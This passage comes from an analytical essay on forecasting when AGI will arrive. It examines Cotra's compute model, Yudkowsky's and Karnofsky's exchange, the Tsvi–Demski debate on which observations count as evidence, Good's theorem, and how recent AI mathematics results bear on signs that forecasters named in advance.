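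| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only hardware, spending and training length corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes almost nine of the ten years. Cotra's model has a distribution of requirements instead of a single distance, so these are not her dates. Davidson's version also allows for AI speeding up AI research, which by itself had moved the forecast for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put all the new numbers into Davidson's version, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

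The growth rate affects the forecast more than the anchors do, although the anchors attracted most of the criticism. At a growth rate of 3.6× a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation required moves the date by less than two years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates.

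This also helps to explain why the model was overconfident. Cotra used a wide distribution for the requirement but, as the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out, a single value for each halving time. As a result, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by the median date in a typical forecast today. A forecaster building such a model should put the widest ranges on the inputs that affect the answer most, even if other inputs look stranger.

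The corrected rate may be wrong as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025). All three imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. The estimates are surprisingly close, given that they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI estimated the computation needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling price of running models at a given level of performance and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

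The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match earlier models' capabilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. If the 60× rate had applied since 2020, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about five years. Either twelve is too few, or the rate of catching up is the wrong input for a forecast about the most advanced systems.

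### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the method is wrong whatever numbers go into it. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imagined dialogue with several forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it around 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow as he had predicted.

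According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have no good measure of knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the requirement. They can't infer the requirement from the computation done by brains or by evolution, because engineers will build AGI in a different way.

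He compares this with forecasting from energy use. A human brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. We can see that comparing their energy use is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. They presumably use computation just as differently, but we know less about the details, so comparing their computation seems more reasonable than it is.

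Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by assuming that algorithmic progress halves the computing power required every two or three years. Yudkowsky replies that a steady halving can't describe what happened when researchers changed methods. At that rate, someone using 2006 techniques could reproduce any AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing power. But in 2006, researchers couldn't get useful results from very deep networks, however much computing power they had.

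He was right to be suspicious of this input, which turned out to be the worst one. But he also expected that scaling up GPT-3's design would probably stop producing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Alexander finds that progress from scaling has mostly continued as predicted, and that no change of method has yet made effective compute useless as a measure. That weakens the 20-watt comparison, since nobody could have forecast the past six years of AI by comparing its power consumption with a brain's. But the scaling record doesn't show that the anchors are in the right place, since someone who thinks AGI requires a missing idea can accept that record and still reject the anchors.

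### Whether uncertainty should make a forecast later

Later in the dialogue, a character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that he should move towards Cotra's later date simply because he might be wrong. Humbali reasons that an early forecast concentrates probability in a few years, and that someone less sure of their views should spread it more evenly over time, which moves the median later.

Yudkowsky answers with a hypothetical forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. It is spread over far more years than Cotra's, so by Humbali's reasoning it should be much less confident. But it also implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim. Humbali agrees that this would be overconfident, but can't explain why the median should be pushed back to 30 years and no further.

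A forecaster can become less certain without changing the median. Suppose the middle half of a distribution runs from 10 to 22.5 years from now, with a median of 15. Widening that range to 5–45 years with the same median makes both early and late arrival more likely.

If doubt about a model does move the forecast, the direction depends on what the forecaster would believe without that model. Suppose they trust their own model 70% and would otherwise use Cotra's, which gave an 18% chance by 2036. Combining the two would lower a forecast of 60% to about 47%, but raise a forecast of 5% to about 9%. Humbali treats Cotra's forecast as the natural fallback, which Yudkowsky disputes.

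A forecaster can still have good reasons to move a forecast later. Halstead did so at the AI Futures Project, partly because of unknown factors outside the model. This adjustment is sound if such factors are more likely to delay AI than to speed it up, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's estimate. Cotra estimates when training a brain-sized network, an expensive route to transformative AI, would become affordable. She doesn't assume that people will take that route, and somebody may well have found a cheaper one by then, so her estimate is a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI will take.

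Cotra had made this point herself. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of advanced AI in the next few years, because data or testing might delay it even if the computing power was affordable. She also thought the model probably underestimated the chance in the distant future, when other routes to advanced AI were likely. Overall, she treated its output as a rough central estimate.

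Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper bound. It works only if the expensive route would succeed, and he thought it probably wouldn't. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, especially with decades of further improvements. The record since then supports Karnofsky's view, but the question will stay open until somebody builds AGI. Yudkowsky also conceded some merit in the complaint that he couldn't consistently call the estimate both uninformative about when AGI will arrive and predictably too late.

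Karnofsky was less troubled by Moravec's failure too. He expected transformative AI around 2060, and a forecast of 2010 to 2020 seemed to him rather good compared with most people's feeling in 1988 that nothing like it was remotely close. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra's report gives no positive reason to change your mind if you expect AGI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, which is the point that matters for Humbali.

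An upper bound is only part of a prior, however. We can know that something will probably take no more than thirty years without knowing how likely it is to take ten.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo ran into this problem with his 2021 essay "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude). He described what researchers might build with the ideas of the time and a trillion times as much computing power, and argued that this would probably be enough for transformative AI. He also thought that anyone who agreed should raise their probability that much smaller amounts, which companies might have within a decade, would be enough.

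One reader found this strange and asked why showing that something can be done with a trillion dollars should make anyone think it more likely that it can be done with a million.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Someone is building a bridge near your town, and you think it could take anywhere from a hundred to a billion tons of steel. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You should rule out amounts above that and spread their probability over the remaining amounts, in proportion to the probability each already had. Small amounts become more likely, even though you learned nothing specific about small bridges.

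Another reader replied that this isn't always correct, and gave an example with two coins. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Spreading its 25% over scores 1 and 2 in proportion to their probabilities would give 67% and 33%, but the correct answer is 50% each, because the coins are independent.

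As Kokotajlo pointed out, the rule for updating still works here. Learning that the second coin landed heads also rules out half the ways of scoring 1, those where it landed tails. So the dispute is about whether an argument that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough also rules out some of the ways six might have been enough. In the invented numbers below, the argument cuts the probability of needing more than twelve from 40% to 10%.

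| Extra orders of magnitude needed | Before the argument | After, if it moves in proportion | After, if success with six depends on something separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| More than 12 | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The last column suits a forecaster who thinks six orders of magnitude would be enough only if some surprising combination of techniques worked. An argument about scaling up known techniques has little bearing on whether such a combination would work.

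Kokotajlo also argued that a probability distribution shouldn't drop sharply at one point. His scenarios would work almost as well with eleven orders of magnitude, or ten. He therefore thought that someone who gives 80% to twelve being enough should give at least 50% to nine and perhaps 25% to six. A much steeper fall would mean claiming to know the requirement very precisely. This is a good reason to smooth the range just below twelve, but a weaker one further down, where the scenarios would no longer work. The second reader came to think that the lowest range should rise somewhat, but by less than its proportional share, which seems right.

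The dispute now matters less than it did. If effective compute has grown by 10.7× a year since 2020, it will have grown by about six orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, most of the first row is gone. Removing all of it leaves 86% on 7 to 12 orders in the proportional case and 87.5% in the other, so two forecasters who disagreed about the argument would end up in nearly the same place. (Removing all of it goes slightly too far, because companies may not have made full use of computing power that has only just become available.)

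### Evidence hidden in the inputs

Many inputs to a model of this kind already contain observations about AI, although the model looks like a prior because it starts from brains and evolution. A forecaster who doesn't notice these observations will count them again later.

The clearest case is a correction Cotra made to all her anchors. Under some of them, especially the lifetime anchor, there was a real chance that an amount of computation companies could already afford in 2020 would be enough to train a transformative model. She thought that if so little were enough, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic impact. She therefore ruled out anything below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used, at a cost of around \$1 million, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, she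 reduced the probability by less as the amount of computation rose. This correction removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and 10% under the short-horizon one.

Cotra's distribution already takes into account that transformative AI had not arrived by 2020. Davidson uses the same fact when he counts failed years to calculate his base rate. A forecaster can average the two results, but lowering Cotra's forecast because of 64 years of failure before 2021 would count those years twice.

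The remedy is to list every assumption with its source and date, and mark the ones that already contain observations of AI progress. For Cotra's model, with the later correction to algorithmic progress, the list would begin like this:

| Assumption | Source and date | AI progress already included |
|---|---|---|
| The brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second | Estimates from neuroscience, 2020 | None |
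| A transformative model needs ten times that | Cotra's judgement, 2020 | How sophisticated neural networks seemed in 2020 |
| Data needs grow with parameters to the power of about 0.8 | Theory and experiments on neural networks, to 2020 | How existing networks learn |
| Very small amounts of computation are not enough | Absence of transformative AI, 2020 | All failures up to 2020 |
| Weights on the anchors | Cotra's judgement, July 2020 | Successes in language and vision, and how many examples networks needed |
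| Algorithms improve by 30% a year | Hernandez and Brown, data from 2012 to 2019, slowed by judgement | Progress in image recognition |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | Epoch AI, in Crox's 2025 report card | Progress in more recent AI, including language models |

The dates of a model's inputs matter most when someone updates the model. A forecaster who keeps the 2020 inputs can treat everything since then as evidence, including the boom in spending and the faster algorithms. If the forecaster uses the new inputs, the prior already includes those developments, and only other observations should change it. Counting them again would repeat the mistake of the 2012 start date. For example, if the new inputs raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 30% to 60% (a likelihood ratio of 3.5), updating again on the same spending and efficiency figures would raise it to 84%.

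The same check applies to models that extrapolate time horizons instead of computing power, because their main input is itself a record of what AI systems can do.

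## Deciding which observations count as evidence

A forecaster with a prior has to decide which observations should change it. AI systems hold conversations, pass exams and write software, and companies spend more on them every year. Some forecasters take all of this as evidence that AGI is near. Others think we would see much the same things if AGI were fifty years away, so they wait for more specific evidence.

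*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate between the two sides from July 2025. Tsvi, who posts as TsviBT, asks how anyone can be confident that AGI will arrive within a few years, and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who was fairly confident of it, tries to explain. Demski began with a probability of 50–60% by about 2030, and Tsvi with 0.5–1%. The odds for 60% are about 150 times the odds for 1%. Demski was forecasting superintelligence, AI that can do almost anything better than humans. Tsvi means a system that could change the world as much as humanity has, by working out how to work things out. Both definitions set a higher bar than the usual one for AGI, and they are too similar to explain the gap between the forecasts.

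### Tsvi's argument from missing ideas

Tsvi's argument has five steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge. Before we look at any evidence, AGI is therefore probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
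4. We therefore know little about how much is missing, although what we have seen favours somewhat earlier dates.
5. Someone who knows this little should spread their forecast over many decades.

Demski accepts that some ideas are needed, but expects them to be easier to find. He also points out that steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one. Tsvi agrees, but replies that we can't infer from this when they will finish. To predict a bridge within a few years, we would need to know what the first bridge requires and how much of that is still unsolved.

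The last step needs more support than Tsvi gives it. As Yudkowsky's exchange with Humbali showed, being uncertain doesn't determine where the median should go. Tsvi's late dates come instead from his view that the missing ideas are rare. He thinks most researchers never have one and even a genius has only a few. In his earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years and put his median around 2075.

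The third step determines what he counts as evidence. He looks for signs that a system can form ideas for itself instead of copying them, and reinventing a known concept would count. He thinks a child, for example, works out what a chair is largely on their own and learns the word afterwards.

Tsvi listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years: come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science by themselves, and match current models after training on 300 times less data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less.) Learning from much less data would shorten his timeline somewhat, and forming interesting concepts independently would shorten it a lot.

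### Why fluent answers may be weak evidence

If a person talks fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, we can infer that they understand it. They will probably recognise the same structures in a new setting and see what changes when a definition changes. Tsvi argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this inference fails for language models. Developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. The abilities that best indicate understanding take a long time to show, are hard to score and leave few examples to learn from. Mathematicians, for instance, publish their proofs but rarely the false starts that led to them.

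Tsvi thinks a fluent answer is very probable if a model has the ideas needed for general intelligence, and nearly as probable if it has only absorbed a lot of human writing. With invented probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, the likelihood ratio is less than 1.1. The same answer from a student who had read one textbook would have a much higher ratio, because few students could give it without understanding the subject.

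Tsvi objects similarly to the claim that AGI is near because researchers have removed the known obstacles. He argues that a bridge doesn't stand merely because nothing is stopping it. Kokotajlo replies that some things do work this way, since animal breeders succeed without understanding the biology. Tsvi answers that breeders start with genomes that evolution has already optimised, and AI researchers have nothing comparable to select from.

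The objection also applies to forecasts based on computing power. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that AGI is unusually likely in any given year now, because companies are moving so quickly through the amounts of computing power it might require. Tsvi thinks this argument works only if every necessary input is growing at that rate. He believes AGI also needs deep original thinking about intelligence, which has grown much more slowly.

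### Demski's case for counting broad evidence

Demski first pointed to the steady improvement in language models, from elementary-school writing with GPT-1 in 2018 to graduate level with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. He suggested that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around the human level. Tsvi replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

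He then noted that AI companies had responded to that limit twice in four years by adding a training method with a higher limit.

| Training method | When it became prominent | The best it could achieve, according to Demski |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human text | GPT-1, 2018 | Whatever people can produce in large quantities |
| Learning from human ratings of answers | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Whatever people can recognise as better |
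| Practising on problems with checkable answers | Reasoning models, September 2024 | Whatever people can test |

People can test performance far above their own, so Demski no longer expected human data to limit progress. He also took these changes as a sign that the companies would find another method when the current one stopped working.

He also counts generality as evidence. Earlier AI systems, such as chess programs, did only what people had built them to do. He sees an enormous gap between them and language models, which let him talk to his computer much as he would to a person.

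Demski also changed his mind because of evidence about data efficiency. He used to think that language models needed so much text because their design couldn't represent human concepts. If that were true, a model trained on roughly as much language as a person encounters should have been unable to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Models in the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, did reach it. Tsvi was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is far worse than current models. Demski was still right to count the result against his old theory, which predicted otherwise, but the result doesn't show that the same approach would work at the level of current models.

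Demski's most important argument is that AI may bring superintelligence closer without much creativity. He thinks turning ideas into working programs has always been a major bottleneck in AI research. A professor's vision might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI could cut that to a few weeks, people could try all the ideas that nobody has had time for, and the results would help them think of better ones.

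Tsvi agrees that AI can speed up research, but doubts that it will more than double the rate of progress towards AGI, because having ten times as much free time doesn't give anyone ten times as many deep ideas. He also thinks that companies like OpenAI mostly aren't working on the missing ideas, so making their work three times faster wouldn't help.

This disagreement determines how much a finding like METR's about Anthropic should matter. If Demski is right about the bottleneck, faster research at an AI company is a direct sign that superintelligence is getting closer. On Tsvi's view, the company may only be getting faster at improving systems that will never be generally intelligent.

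### The "god of the gaps" objection

Demski worries that "creativity" works in debates about AI like a "god of the gaps" argument, which credits God with whatever science hasn't yet explained. Anyone can list the things that AI can't do yet, call them fundamental, and revise the list when AI does one of them.

Demski and Tsvi disagreed about what an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed. The researchers trained language models on a function's inputs and outputs without showing them its code, and the models could sometimes write the code themselves. Demski saw a little creativity in this. Tsvi thought the models had only attached a label to a concept they already had, and that this wasn't the important part.

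The best answer to Demski's objection is to name the signs in advance, as Tsvi did, though he warned that a system might satisfy his wording without doing what he meant. For instance, developers could train a small model on the internal workings of a large one and then claim that the small model needed very little data. It would be reasonable to reject that result, because the small model would have copied what the large one learned from a vast amount of text.

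A reader suggested that Tsvi could persuade more people by describing signs that someone else could judge. Tsvi replied that we often rely on judgements we can't define precisely, such as whether a defendant intended a crime. That is true, but courts have a third party make that judgement. If only Tsvi can tell whether a sign has appeared, its absence can't do much to persuade anyone else.

Another exchange under the essay produced a better sign. A reader imagined a system that starts from the axioms of set theory, sees no human mathematics, and solves more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Tsvi agreed that this would be "really crazy to see", but he would be much less sure what it meant if the system solved 25%. Other people could check a result like this, although they would still have to agree on what counts as human mathematics.

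Forecasters who agree to name signs in advance can still disagree about which signs to name. Cole Wyeth, who commented on the debate, shares Tsvi's doubts about short timelines but thinks the clearest weakness of language models is agency, the ability to get things done. At the time, Anthropic's Claude was making terrible decisions running a small vending business. Wyeth said that competent agency would bring him to at least 75% on short timelines, and that AI completing realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would change his mind. Tsvi expected training to fix many failures like Claude's fairly soon, and didn't think this would show that AGI was close.

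### What justifies the induction?

Tsvi objects to broad evidence mainly because people extend a trend without explaining why it should continue as far as AGI. He compares them to someone who sees carriages with one horse, then two, four and eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but that required replacing horses with engines.

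Demski prefers to imagine two people watching water rise behind a dam. The level has grown exponentially, from under an inch to several feet. Neither person knows exactly how high the dam is, but it would be strange to ignore the rising water just because it has never overflowed.

Tsvi replied that language models had improved quickly by absorbing human writing, a source that is already fully in use. Demski answered that the effects of this were still arriving and might lead to a second source of rapid progress, the automation of research. His answer is better than extending the trend because it gives a reason for progress to continue, but it makes the forecast depend on whether automated research will work.

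A participant called Mateusz argued that although Demski could suggest a way around each weakness of language models that Tsvi named, he should expect others that nobody had identified yet. Demski compared AI research to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. He said researchers don't need to foresee every problem, because a failed experiment sets them back only a little and they can try again. Mateusz pointed out that unlimited retries might make success likely eventually, but Demski was claiming a 60% chance by 2030.

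Each solved problem is some evidence that researchers can solve the next, but a forecast for 2030 also needs an estimate of how many problems remain and how long each will take.

### Why Demski lowered his forecast

Near the end of the debate, Demski worked through what would have to happen for superintelligence to arrive before 2030. AI companies had introduced a major new training method about once every two years. At that rate, people would find only one or two more before AI became useful enough to speed up the search for new methods.

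AI research assistants capable of major innovation would then have to come either from just one or two new methods or from larger training runs before the money for scaling ran out around 2028. He had already said that he wouldn't give scaling alone more than a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by 2030. Asked whether the whole scenario was plausible, he wrote that he wasn't sure and was down to about 30%.

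Falling from 60% to 30% divides the odds by 3.5, and falling from 50% divides them by 2.3. Demski made a change this large without learning of any new AI result. He had counted the companies' ability to change methods as evidence for an early date, without working out how many changes they had time for. Other forecasters can make the same check by listing the steps their date requires and comparing them with how often such steps have happened.

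The fall in Demski's estimate is weak evidence about AI itself, because he says his median has tended to depend on whom he talked to most recently. It is decades away after he talks to Tsvi and less than ten years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. Even after the fall, he gave 30%, at least thirty times Tsvi's figure.

### Accepting only rigorous evidence

Some critics of short timelines would exclude broad evidence for a different reason. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on an effective altruism forum, asks for the standard of evidence-based policy, meaning high-quality studies that other researchers have scrutinised and replicated. It rejects stories, intuitions and models built on guesses. It also warns against "evidence mismatch", or using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, METR's time horizons come mostly from programming tasks that a computer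 can check, so the post denies that they are evidence of progress in other fields.

The warning about mismatch is useful. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, and a higher score may then be weak evidence of anything else. But a poor match usually weakens evidence without making it worthless. If progress in programming is even slightly more probable when AGI is near than when it is not, its likelihood ratio is above 1, so it is some evidence that AGI is near.

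A commenter made much the same point in reply, arguing that scaling trends, benchmarks and METR's work are evidence, even if not strong evidence. The commenter also denied that forecasts of AGI face a special burden of proof. Governments and donors have to decide what to do before rigorous studies exist, and keeping current policy is one option. The post's author answered that donors can fund causes with better evidence. That may be a good reason to fund something else, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate the probability of AGI.

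### Total evidence and Good's theorem

In philosophy, the principle of total evidence is the rule that forecasters should base their probabilities on all the relevant evidence they have. It goes back to Carnap's *On the application of inductive logic* (1947).

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, gave in 1931. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and you know that 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both figures are correct for the information they use, and it is surprisingly hard to say why you should prefer the second.

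The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if an observation takes no money, time or effort, someone who makes it before choosing can expect to do at least as well as someone who chooses without it.

Suppose a donor can fund either a quick project, worth 10 if AGI arrives within ten years, or a slow project, worth 10 if AGI arrives later. Each is worth nothing otherwise. The donor gives a 30% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. A free test has an 80% chance of being positive if AGI will arrive within ten years and a 20% chance if it will arrive later. Each entry below is the probability that the project is worth 10 and the test gives that result, multiplied by 10.

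| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Slow project | 1.4 | 5.6 | 7 |

Without the test, the donor should choose the slow project, with an expected value of 7. With the test, they can take the better entry in each column, which gives 2.4 + 5.6 = 8. Good's proof is the general version of this comparison. If f(j, k) is the entry for choice j and result k, then

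$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

On the left side, the donor makes the best choice for each result, and on the right side, the donor makes one choice for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the donor could make the same choice for every result. It is larger only if some result would change the donor's choice.

Now suppose the test is weak, with a 60% chance of a positive result if AGI is near and 40% if it is far off. The slow project is then better whatever the result, so the expected value stays at 7. With three independent tests of this kind, however, the expected value rises to 7.2, because three positive results would make the quick project the better choice. A donor who ignored each test because it was too weak to matter would miss this gain.

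Good's theorem also covers evidence that a forecaster already has. Torsell explains that Good treated this evidence as a record, and treated consulting the record as another free observation. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, which helps when people dispute what an AI system did.

The philosopher Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem does not hold for every possible decision. It applies only if making the observation takes no time, effort or money and does not affect whether the available choices succeed. Reading and checking hundreds of AI results takes time, so a forecaster can reasonably skip those that are unlikely to matter.

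The theorem also uses the forecaster's own probabilities to calculate expected value, so someone who badly overestimates the likelihood ratio of a benchmark result might do better in practice by ignoring it. This is the strongest argument for counting only narrow evidence. It supports giving broad evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1 when its meaning is unclear, but not a ratio of exactly 1 for all broad evidence.

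Tsvi writes that the existence of today's language models should somewhat shorten people's timelines, so he and Demski both count broad evidence. They disagree about how much weight to give it.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against waiting for an unmistakable sign before acting. He draws on an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but people in groups often sat still for fear of looking foolish.

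A fire alarm lets people leave a building without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. But it isn't especially good evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky says, in a passage quoted in the blog post *What's a fire alarm for?*, that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence. He expects no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. People once suggested that winning at chess or Go, or passing the Turing test, would show that AGI was imminent. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, AI has done these things, but most people did not draw that conclusion.

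Yudkowsky adds that important technologies have often seemed decades away, even to scientists, five years before they arrived. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away since before the reader was born. Both can be true, and if experts often misjudge AGI's distance in both directions, their impressions are weak evidence either way.

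The fire-alarm argument is mainly about when to act, but it also affects how a forecaster should treat the absence of a narrow sign. The longer before AGI the sign should appear, the more its absence should lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance in the next ten years, spread evenly, and is certain that a particular sign will come at least two years before it. If the sign hasn't appeared, AGI can't arrive in the next two years. This removes 6 of the 30 percentage points and leaves 24 out of the remaining 94, or about 26%. If the sign had to come at least eight years before AGI, its absence would cut the forecast to about 8%.

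Anyone who rules out AGI for decades because original concepts are absent must therefore believe that such concepts would appear decades before AGI. Tsvi's low figure for 2030 doesn't depend on this belief, because it also comes from his prior about how rare the missing ideas are.

### Whether an observation separates near from far

Both sides can accept that an observation is evidence for AGI being near only if it is more probable when AGI is near than when it is far off. A result that is equally probable either way shouldn't change the forecast, however impressive it is.

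Cotra's lifetime anchor and her much more demanding long-horizon anchor show how to apply the test. In an online discussion of the anchors, one participant pointed out that both are compatible with AI getting steadily better at short language tasks, so this progress isn't evidence for one over the other.

Evidence would favour the lifetime anchor if models generalised unexpectedly well, so that one trained on short tasks could also do much longer ones with little extra training. The participant admitted that this would be hard to judge, since the long-horizon anchor also allows for some generalisation. A forecaster would need to say beforehand how much to expect under each anchor. Building AGI within five years, at least, would obviously count in favour of the lifetime anchor.

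The same test shows why a long run of similar results can become less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI performance has a 90% chance of rising in a given year under two possibilities and a 30% chance under a third.

| Possibility | At the start | After one year of gains | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Performance keeps rising, but essential ideas are missing | 40% | 55% | 62% |
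| Current methods soon stall | 40% | 18% | 7% |

The first year of gains is some evidence that AGI is near because it makes a stall less likely. Later years add less because a stall is already unlikely enough that ruling it out further changes little. However many years of gains follow, the probability that AGI is near can never exceed a third, because gains are just as likely if progress continues without AGI being near. An observation ten times as likely if AGI is near as otherwise would raise that probability from 31% to 82%.

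Tsvi makes a similar argument, though he says he isn't sure of the reasoning. He thinks early language models already ruled out the theories that later progress would have contradicted, so further progress of the same kind adds little evidence. Demski would question the 90% in the second row. He expects models will eventually have to invent new abstractions to get better at proving theorems. If so, performance couldn't keep rising without the essential ideas, and continued gains on hard enough problems would be evidence that AGI was near.

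Their disagreement is then about particular tasks, and they can address it in advance. Demski did this for games in the comments on the debate. He expected companies to start training language models to play games, and said he would move his forecast significantly later if the models were still below a child's level at the end of 2025. He excluded Pokémon because developers had already adapted their tools to it and a company might train a model specifically to win it.

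## Checking specific signs against what has happened

In July 2025, Tsvi and Cole Wyeth both doubted that AGI was close, and both named things AI would have to do to change their minds. AI models have since solved long-standing problems in mathematics, which bears directly on one of the things Tsvi named and indirectly on several others.

Tsvi had copied his three signs from one of his earlier comments. Wyeth's test was "competent agentic behavior". He gave a vending business and some video games as examples of AI failing it, and added the sign about software when another commenter asked him to be more specific.

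| Sign | Wording in July 2025 | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts (Tsvi) | "many math concepts that mathematicians consider interesting", as good as human ones and produced unaided | How many, and which mathematicians decide |
| Science (Tsvi) | "Do insightful science on its own" | How much human help is too much |
| Data (Tsvi) | The level of current models "with 300x less training data" | What counts as data |
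| Business (Wyeth) | Running vending machines without terrible decisions | How well, and for how long |
| Games (Wyeth) | Finishing games such as Pokémon without changes to the model's tools along the way | Whether developers may train the model on the game |
| Software (Wyeth) | "time horizons on realistic SWE tasks pass 8-16 hours" | The success rate, and what makes a task realistic |

### New theorems and new concepts

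In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with about $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ could be 0.014. OpenAI had sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

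On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims to have solved 63% of the problems fully and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases.

The best-known result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip. The model's proof rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. A human who did this would instantly get a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said, according to The Straits Times'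 *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

This is a big change from July 2025, when Demski said that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically produce a plausible proof with a basic error, usually assuming what it was meant to prove. He said newer models had only made the errors harder to spot.

However, Tsvi asked for concepts, and a proof doesn't have to contain a new one. A concept is an idea like "group" or "limit" that people can use on many problems besides its original one. The zeta paper contains a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by filtering out unwanted ones, and Leech and colleagues link to a follow-up paper. But they also quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, and the manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

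The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is perhaps better evidence. In the version the model worked on, the problem is whether any algorithm can determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain type of formula. The model's proof does not need such a definition, but it relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

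In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 results and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with these ideas if and when they understand them. That is still a prediction. Tsvi's sign requires mathematicians to find the concepts interesting, which they can't do until they understand them.

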